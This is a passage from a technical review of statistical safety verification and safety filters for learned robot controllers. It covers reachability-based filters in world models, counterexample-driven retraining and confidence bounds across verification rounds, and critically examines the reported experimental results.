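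$$\mathbb{P}(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \ge \frac{M}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The guarantee is called semi-probabilistic because it is statistical over starting states but covers the worst case over codes. The bound is conservative because the code can change at every step, so the proof includes runs in which the lighting flickers between extremes.

They use $N = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes the square root 0.030, so the formula guarantees only 97.0% even if every start is verified. The plain binomial limit would give 99.85% from the same result, so they could strengthen their bounds without any new computation.

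Ma and colleagues also train the controller to be easier to verify. They add a term to the training loss that penalises large reachable sets, and they start with short runs and gradually lengthen them. They tested this on aircraft taxiing, simulated lane following, a physical one-tenth-scale car and a simulated drone. The first three use images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the drone uses 64 by 64. They plot the guaranteed probability against the number of steps and report higher bounds than three other safe training methods achieve, but they don't give exact values or run times.

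Two details of the experiments limit these guarantees. The aircraft generator learned from positions up to 10 metres from the centre line, but the safety threshold in the performance tests is 12.5 metres. For simulated lane following, the training positions extend to 0.8 metres and the threshold is 1 metre. If the verification used the same thresholds, it could count a run as safe even if the run passed through states for which the generator had no training images. For the drone, the listed safety properties are an altitude between 0.2 and 15 metres and a tilt of at most 1.2 radians, or about 69°. They do not include avoiding the obstacle, although that is the drone's task.

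### Measuring the difference from the real camera

Ma and colleagues go further than the earlier work by including the generator's error in their theorem. Let $h(s, \omega)$ be the real camera image in state $s$, where $\omega$ stands for lighting and everything else about the surroundings. They assume that for every $s$ and $\omega$ there is some code $z$ with

$$\lVert h(s, \omega) - g(s, z)\rVert \le \eta.$$

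If this holds, every real image is within a distance $\eta$ of some generated image. A proof that covers all images within that distance of a generated image then also covers the real camera, if the equations of motion are correct.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in their preprint without testing it. For the 2026 version, they took a separate set of real images and searched for the code that best reproduced each one. The average error fell rapidly as they enlarged the latent space. The search may miss the best code, so the lowest achievable errors may be lower than those measured.

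But the assumption concerns the worst image, and the average error can be small even when the worst error is large. Suppose 99 of 100 images have a mean squared error of 0.001 and the last has an error of 0.1. The average is about 0.002. With 128 pixels, $\eta$ must be at least 3.6 to cover the last image, ten times the 0.36 that is enough for the others. The main text gives no value of $\eta$ for the verification. If the verification used $\eta = 0$, the guarantee covers only generated images, as in the work of Katz and colleagues.

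An engineer could replace the worst-case assumption with a statistical one by recording 2,000 real runs and finding the largest image error in each. If none exceeded $\eta$, she could claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.15% of new runs contain an error above $\eta$. But she could also count the controller's failures in those runs directly, without a generator or a proof.

### Reachability and the safety value function

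These proofs all still rely on known equations of motion. Nobody has usable equations for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, so some researchers learn the dynamics as well.

They use reachability analysis, which calculates where a system can go. To find the cells from which the aircraft might leave the runway, Katz and colleagues work backwards from failure, following only the actions that their controller could take. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also works backwards from failure, but it considers every action available to the robot. It starts with a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative in states that count as failures. If action $a$ takes the system from $s$ to $f(s, a)$, the safety value function is

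$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is 10 metres from a wall. At 8 m/s it needs 6.4 metres to stop, so $V = 3.6$. At 11 m/s it needs 12.1 metres, so $V = -2.1$, which means the car can no longer avoid hitting the wall, even though it hasn't hit it yet.

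The border $V = 0$ therefore separates states where failure is avoidable from states where it isn't, like the border Tappler and colleagues looked for in Super Mario Bros.

### Safety filters in a learned world model

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy estimate $V$ inside a world model, which consists of an encoder that turns images into latent codes and a network that predicts the next code from the current code and action. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies the margin. Reinforcement learning then estimates $V$ from runs simulated in the world model, without further trials on the robot.

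The result is a safety filter that can supervise any controller. Before each action, it predicts the next code. If $V$ at that code is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action it estimates to be safest.

To make learning stable, Nakamura and colleagues discount the future by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

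With exact models, a negative $V$ still means failure is unavoidable, but a positive $V$ no longer means the robot can stay safe. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 in safe states and −1 in failures. If failure is certain in $n$ steps, then $V = 1 - 2\gamma^n$, which is 0.28 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 20$. A threshold above 0, such as the 0.3 used on the physical robot, catches some of these cases, and a $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces the problem.

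The first test was a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a task for which it is possible to compute which states are safe. The filter, which used camera images and the car's heading, wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A filter with access to the true state and dynamics wrongly classified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. The image-based filter kept the car clear of the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which perfect control avoids it, and the other filter did so from 246.

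In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours. It knocked one over in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and in 20% with it. With the filter, the arm also completed the task in 80% of runs, up from 64%. Another filter, based on estimated risk, reduced violations to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

The physical test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. A deliberately unsafe controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter clearly improved the result, but with only 15 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the filtered controller's spill rate is still about 51%.

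The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer. The encoder probably treated them as similar bags, but the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. Nakamura and colleagues say that the practical method has no formal guarantee. Even a perfect solution for $V$ would guarantee safety only under the model's dynamics and the classifier's definition of failure.

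### Gradual and adjustable filters

A filter that waits until $V$ reaches its threshold intervenes abruptly and late. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a smoother alternative, which learns a value $Q(z, a)$ for each action and uses it like a barrier certificate. In the usual form of such a filter, it picks the action closest to the controller's choice that satisfies

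$$Q(z, a) \ge (1-\lambda)\,V(z).$$

This is the stronger step condition for barrier certificates, applied to the choice of action. If $V = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the filter allows any action with a value of at least 0.45, so the margin can shrink only gradually. When $V$ is nonnegative, the safest action always qualifies because its value is $V$. These properties hold only as far as the learned $Q$ and $V$ are accurate, so the barrier has the same limits as the world model.

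The original filter also needs new training for each new safety constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting the user specify the constraint with an image while the robot is running. During training, any image in the data can serve as an example of something to avoid.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model can also make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car with two areas to avoid. The training data had no examples of the car entering one of these areas. When the world model simulated the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe.

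Looking at the predicted code doesn't reveal this error, because the code represents an ordinary, safe state. Seo and colleagues instead train several networks to predict the next code and measure how much they disagree. Their measure subtracts the uncertainty that each network reports on its own, so ordinary randomness in the dynamics doesn't count. If $u$ is the disagreement and $c$ the highest level allowed, the new margin is

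$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(c - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. A prediction with too much disagreement then counts as a failure, and the filter steers the robot away from it in advance. They report that this prevented failures in simulation and on a physical robot arm, including in a game of Jenga, even though the training data covered few of the possible hazards.

They choose $c$ by conformal prediction, using complete recorded runs because steps within a run depend on one another. This guarantees that the filter accepts most transitions of the kind found in the training data. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but gives no bound on how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will detect. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction.

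*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the robot's observations instead. After each step, the method compares the predicted code with the code of the actual camera image. It uses recent errors to build a set of plausible codes around the next prediction, then takes the lowest value of $V$ in that set. If $V$ is 0.4 at the predicted code but −0.1 elsewhere in the set, the filter intervenes. The filter intervenes more readily when recent errors are larger.

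This measures how far the model differs from the world while the robot is running, but only in the information the encoder keeps. In the earlier example, where the encoder drops the dangerous variable, the code remains 0, so a model can predict it perfectly right up to the failure. The overlap measure of Mootz and colleagues can detect this kind of problem because it compares the codes with recorded outcomes.

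## Retraining on the generated scenarios and verifying again

Once an engineer has test scenarios near the border of the safe region, she can train the controller on them and measure whether it has become safer. Prashant and Easwaran tried this cycle on cart-pole and on Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. The bounds they report improved, but it is harder to tell how much safer the controllers became.

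### Two phases of training

In Phase 1, Prashant and Easwaran trained the controller on images with PPO for 100,000 episodes. They then used Corollary 6 to calculate $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ from 1,000 runs, with $\delta = 0.001$. In Phase 2, they trained the controller for another 100,000 episodes from the starting states that Algorithm 2 selects, and calculated both bounds again.

For comparison, they also ran six other second phases of the same length. Three come from research on curricula, which are sequences of training tasks adapted to what the agent can already do.

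- Vanilla PPO continues the training of Phase 1 unchanged.
- Epsilon-greedy PPO makes the agent take a random action 20% of the time, so that it visits more states.
- Perturbed exploration adds Gaussian noise to the transitions, so the same action can lead to slightly different next states.
- CoDE trains a second agent to build environments that match the first agent's current skill.
- Genetic curriculum looks for scenarios in which the agent fails, then recombines and mutates them to produce similar ones.
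- Curriculum adversarial training has an adversary disturb the agent's input, and the agent learns to cope with the disturbances.

The table gives the results as averages over several training runs, with reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Training | Ant: $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ | Difference | Reward | Cart-pole: $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
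| Phase 1 only | 0.11, 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.21, 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Prashant and Easwaran's Phase 2 | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Vanilla PPO | 0.20, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.21, 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Epsilon-greedy PPO | 0.22, 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.19, 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Perturbed exploration | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| CoDE | 0.08, 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.15, 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
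| Genetic curriculum | 0.14, 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.06, 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09, 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.10, 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.95 |

### How much safer the controllers became

Prashant and Easwaran judge the methods by the difference between the two bounds, and their method gave the smallest difference. It fell from 0.30 to 0.09 on Ant and from 0.27 to 0.05 on cart-pole. The next best method, curriculum adversarial training, reached 0.15 on Ant and 0.09 on cart-pole.

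But a small difference doesn't mean that a controller is safe. Bounds of 0.30 and 0.32 are closer together than bounds of 0.05 and 0.15, but the second pair is better because both of its bounds are lower. $\varepsilon_1$ measures safety more directly, since it is meant as an upper limit on how often the controller fails. By that measure, CoDE did slightly better on Ant (0.08 against 0.09) and genetic curriculum did better on cart-pole (0.06 against 0.10), while curriculum adversarial training tied on both. Two rivals also earned slightly more reward, curriculum adversarial training on Ant and CoDE on cart-pole.

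Most of the narrowing came from $\varepsilon_2$. On Ant, $\varepsilon_2$ fell by 0.23 and $\varepsilon_1$ by 0.02. The main result therefore depends mostly on $\varepsilon_2$, which is the harder bound to interpret because its reported values don't match the printed rule for counting runs.

On Ant, the $\varepsilon_1$ bounds before and after Phase 2 correspond to at most about 77 and 61 failures in 1,000 runs. Repeating the 1,000 runs with the same controller would typically change such a count by about 8, so in a single comparison this drop could be chance. On cart-pole, the count fell from about 163 to 69, which is far too large a drop to be explained by sampling error.

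Training is also random, however, and two controllers trained the same way from different random seeds can differ much more than two samples of runs from one controller. Prashant and Easwaran average over a range of seeds but don't give the number of seeds or the spread of the results in their main text, so it is unclear whether their 0.05 on cart-pole is reliably better than the rival method's 0.09. They suggest that their method copes better with complex environments, because a rival came close only in cart-pole. But their method led that rival by 0.06 on Ant and 0.04 on cart-pole, and the difference between these leads is too small to support the explanation.

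Two other rows look odd. Vanilla PPO raised $\varepsilon_1$ on Ant from 0.11 to 0.20, even though the reward rose from 0.62 to 0.81. The robot may have learned to move faster and less safely, or results may vary widely between seeds. Perturbed exploration on cart-pole has a failure rate of at most 0.12 but an average reward of only 0.62. A cart-pole run that never fails earns the full reward, so with 12% failures the average should be at least 0.88. Prashant and Easwaran may have recorded the reward with the noise on and the bounds with it off, or their unsafe states may differ from the standard failure rule.

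They say they report results for both of their ways to start a run, placing the agent in a decoded state and looking up a recorded starting state. But the table has only one row for their method, and their description of the experiment mentions only the lookup. If that row gives the lookup results, the experiment shows the effect of training more often from certain recorded starts but doesn't test whether newly generated states help.

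One useful control is also missing. The engineer could retrain from the starting states of the runs that failed, without a VAE or certificates. If that worked equally well, the latent space would have contributed little.

### Choosing training environments by their codes

*CLUTR* (2022) uses a latent space of whole training tasks instead of images. A task is one setting of everything adjustable in the environment, such as the wall positions in a maze. A VAE first learns from randomly generated tasks. A "teacher" network then picks a latent code, the decoder turns it into a task, and the agent trains on that task. The decoder outputs a list of settings, so there is no need to estimate a physical state from an image.

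The teacher's reward is the regret, a measure that *CLUTR* takes from an earlier method called PAIRED. Two agents attempt each task, and the regret is the second agent's reward minus the first's. If the first earns 0.2 and the second 0.9, the regret is 0.7. If a maze has no exit, both earn nothing and the regret is 0, so the teacher gains nothing by choosing it. This guards against unsolvable tasks in the same way as replaying a failed test with a second, reliable controller, but it does so while the tasks are being chosen.

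PAIRED's teacher builds a task one parameter at a time, which requires a different teacher design for each kind of environment. *CLUTR*'s teacher picks a whole task in one step, and the same design works for any environment with a trained VAE.

Regret could replace the two certificates as a guide to useful scenarios, since both identify tasks that the agent can't yet do but could learn. To use it for safety, the engineer would have to redefine regret, because losing reward is different from breaking a constraint. She could count a task only if the first agent breaks the constraint and the second doesn't.

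A latent space of tasks is most useful when a task has many parameters. A starting state in cart-pole consists of four numbers, so an engineer can search those directly.

### Learning the certificate together with the controller

Prashant and Easwaran fit their certificates after Phase 1, and these go out of date as soon as training resumes. In 2021, Yuping Luo and Tengyu Ma avoided this by learning the barrier certificate, the policy and a model of the dynamics together, in repeated rounds. They aimed to train an agent without any safety violations during training. The certificate marks where the current policy is safe, the agent collects data there, and the data improve the model, which can then support a larger safe region.

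The certificate is only as reliable as the learned dynamics. Prashant and Easwaran point out that the method also needs a list of unsafe states in advance, which isn't always available. Mandal and colleagues also retrained the controller and certificate together, but they had exact equations for their spacecraft, so they could check the result with a solver.

### Adding counterexamples to the training set

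An engineer can also do without certificates and train on the failures that random testing finds. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, do this with scenarios that each consist of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances:

1. Choose a small, varied set of scenarios.
2. Train the controller until it is safe in all of them, while raising its reward in the worst one.
3. Test the controller in new random scenarios. A test fails if the controller breaks a constraint or earns less than a promised minimum.
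4. If any test fails, add the failed scenarios to the training set and return to step 2. If none fails, stop.

Training uses an evolution strategy, a search that doesn't need gradients. The program makes two copies of the controller, adds a small random change $\zeta$ to the weights of one, subtracts it from the weights of the other, and runs both. If the copies score $h_+$ and $h_-$, the program moves the original weights in the direction $(h_+ - h_-)\,\zeta$, averaged over many such pairs. Each copy needs only a single score, so the score can be its result in the worst scenario. However, the search needs far more simulated runs than ordinary reinforcement learning.

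With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the zero-failure formula requires 459 safe runs in a row. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci require well over 1,000 safe runs.

They applied the same test to 25 publicly available controllers for four simulated walking robots, checking only safety, and six passed. On Ant, six of seven controllers failed, including one trained with PPO. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot that falls easily, all four failed. Their own controller for Humanoid passed, with a verified minimum reward of 12,240. They write that it never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate allows a fall, or a reward below the minimum, in up to 1% of scenarios.

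### Growing the region in simulation, then testing on hardware

The same loop can also enlarge the region in which a controller is safe. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) begin with a simplified linear model of the robot. They use it to calculate a linear controller and an ellipsoid of starting states from which that controller is provably safe if the model is accurate. They then use the counterexample loop to train a neural controller on random starting states from the ellipsoid.

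When the controller passes, they stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat the loop. If no controller passes on the larger region, they return to the last controller that passed and fix that axis. The procedure ends when every axis is fixed.

They used this method on cart-pole and on a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone with 12 state variables. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If these figures compare volumes, each axis grew by about 57% on average in both systems.

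They compared the method with four controllers trained with the SAC algorithm. The table shows how often each controller broke a constraint in simulation.

| Training method | Cart-pole, initial region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
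| SAC with a penalty for violations | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC correcting the linear controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

The 0% entries mean that no test run failed, which supports a violation probability of at most 1%.

Some of this advantage may come from computing power. The loop took 2.5 hours on 1,000 processor cores for cart-pole and 14 hours for the quadrotor, while the SAC controllers took about 4 and 10 hours on one core. The loop therefore used roughly 600 and 1,400 times as much computing. Adding the failed scenarios to SAC's training as well would help separate their effect from that of the extra computing.

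Curcio and colleagues also tested the controllers on a physical cart-pole and a physical quadrotor, sometimes with a strong fan blowing on them. They used two versions of the neural controller, one trained with noise in its observations and actions and one trained without. On cart-pole, the version trained with noise settled within 1.7 seconds in all six conditions. The version trained without noise took between 14 seconds and the full 20 seconds of the test, and the linear controller took more than 18 seconds in five of the six conditions. The researchers report only one settling time per condition, so it isn't clear how repeatable these results are. On the quadrotor, the version trained with noise followed its route most closely, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

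Controllers that pass verification in simulation can still fail when the simulator doesn't match the system they are later tested on. For comparison, Curcio and colleagues saved the controllers that had passed verification on the initial ellipsoid, before it grew. On cart-pole, the early controller trained without noise couldn't stabilise the pole in their deployment test. On the quadrotor, neither early controller could finish its route in a second, more detailed simulator.

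Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving a controller to hardware, and that the region's size indicates how good the controller is. However, the final controllers had also trained for longer and on more failures. Isolating the effect of region size would require training a controller for just as long on the small region.

### Why old runs no longer count

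Retraining changes the controller, so the engineer needs new runs, and these must begin from new starting states. Suppose a controller fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and she retrains it from the starting states of those 50. If she then repeats the same 1,000 starts and sees no failure, she can't use the zero-failure formula, because the controller was trained on 50 of those starting states. Curcio and colleagues correctly restart verification from scratch after every round of training, and they claim the guarantee only for the final controller that passes.

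The engineer also has to decide which distribution the new starts come from. Suppose 20% of ordinary starting states lead into the gap between the certificates, and the Phase 1 controller fails from 30% of those and from 1% of the others, for an overall failure rate of 6.8%. If retraining lowers the 30% to 10% but raises the 1% to 2%, the overall rate falls to 3.6%, about half the original. But if she measured only from the reselected starts, she would find a 10% failure rate, and by comparing it with the original 6.8% she might conclude that retraining had made the controller worse.

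Prashant and Easwaran don't state which starting states they used for the bounds after Phase 2. They assume that training runs from each starting state are representative of deployment runs from that state, but this assumption doesn't cover how often each starting state occurs. The same uncertainty applies to the competing methods, several of which change the environment during training. A fair comparison would test every controller from the same ordinary starting states, with all added disturbances switched off.

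### Confidence over several rounds

Repeated verification gives a bad controller more chances to pass. If each round passes a controller worse than $\varepsilon$ with probability $\delta$, the probability of at least one false pass in $R$ rounds can be almost $R\delta$. For 20 rounds at $\delta = 0.01$, this probability can be as high as 18%.

An engineer can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ over the rounds. If she wants a total error probability of 0.001 and plans at most ten rounds, she can allow 0.0001 for each. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and no failures, she then needs only about a third more runs per round, 917 instead of 688. If she verifies with 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail, the plain binomial limit rises only from 0.075 to 0.081.

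If she doesn't know how many rounds she will need, she can allow $\delta/(r(r+1))$ in round $r$. These amounts, $\delta/2$, $\delta/6$, $\delta/12$ and so on, never add up to more than $\delta$. If $\delta = 0.001$, the tenth round requires 1,156 runs.

The algorithm in *SMC-ES* uses the same $\delta$ in every round, and the proof covers only one call of the test. In practice, the extra runs probably make up for this. A controller that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has at most about a 0.00004 chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so the total error probability stays below 1% for about 230 rounds.

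Random verification also limits which counterexamples the loop can find. If a failure occurs in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time, in which case the loop will stop. The engineer could look for such failures in scenarios near an estimated border, add any found to the training set, and then use ordinary random runs for the bound.

### A bound for a controller that has not run yet

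New runs are easy to get in a simulator, but a failed run on a physical robot may break something, so an engineer would like an upper bound on the new controller's probability of failure before trying it. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate) derives such a bound from runs of an older controller.

They assume that both controllers choose their actions at random, with probability (or density) $\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)$ for the old one and $\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid s)$ for the new one. Suppose that in every state, the new controller makes no action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the old one does:

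$$\frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)} \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

The probability of a particular run is a product of the probabilities of its start, its actions and its transitions. The starts and transitions are the same for both controllers and cancel. Only the actions differ, each by a factor of at most $\alpha$, so a run of $T$ steps is at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely under the new controller. This holds for every unsafe run, and adding them all up gives

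$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}} = \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

The engineer gets $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ from independent runs of the old controller, using the plain binomial limit and without needing to know the dynamics. Comparing the two controllers involves no sampling, so a single statistical claim about the old controller covers every new one within the ratio. She doesn't have to split $\delta$ across rounds, as long as she always compares with the same old controller.

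The weak point is the exponent. If the engineer lets the bound double over the 500 steps of a cart-pole run, $\alpha$ can be at most $2^{1/500}$, or about 1.0014, so no action may become more than 0.14% more likely. Useful retraining would almost certainly exceed that limit. The method also can't handle deterministic controllers, because the ratio is infinite if the new controller picks an action that the old one never picks.

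Cloete and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without entering a hazardous area. To keep $T$ small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum run length from 100 steps to 21. About 10,000 runs of the old controller gave $\varepsilon_{\text{base}} = 0.009$. They then trained a new controller to reach the goal faster. At each step, they solved a small optimisation problem to replace the new controller's action distribution with the closest one that respected the limit $\alpha$.

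With $\alpha = 1.12$, the guaranteed upper bound on the violation probability was about 0.1, and the robot's average successful run became 2.1% shorter. At $\alpha = 1.25$, the bound reached 1, so it guaranteed nothing.

The actual controllers were much safer than the formula implied. Cloete and colleagues also calculated a bound from 1,000 new episodes for each value of $\alpha$. This bound stayed at about 0.025 up to $\alpha = 1.25$. When they applied the limit during training as well, the bound was still about 0.025 at $\alpha = 100$, and successful runs were 14% shorter. A controller trained without the limit had 19% shorter runs at $\alpha = 100$ but broke the constraint far more often. When new runs are practical, testing the new controller directly gives a much better bound. The ratio is useful mainly for the first cautious trials on a real machine.

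The theorem also covers a change in the starting states. If no start becomes more than $\alpha_0$ times as likely, the bound grows by a further factor of $\alpha_0$. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recorded starts and Phase 2 draws uniformly from 200 of them. Each of those is now five times as likely, so a bound of 0.1 for the old distribution becomes 0.5 for the new one, even if the controller hasn't changed. The theorem can't convert a bound for the new distribution into one for the old, because the other 800 starts now have probability zero, and multiplying zero by a finite factor can't restore their original probability. If the bounds after Phase 2 came only from reselected starts, they don't cover how the controller behaves from the other 80%.
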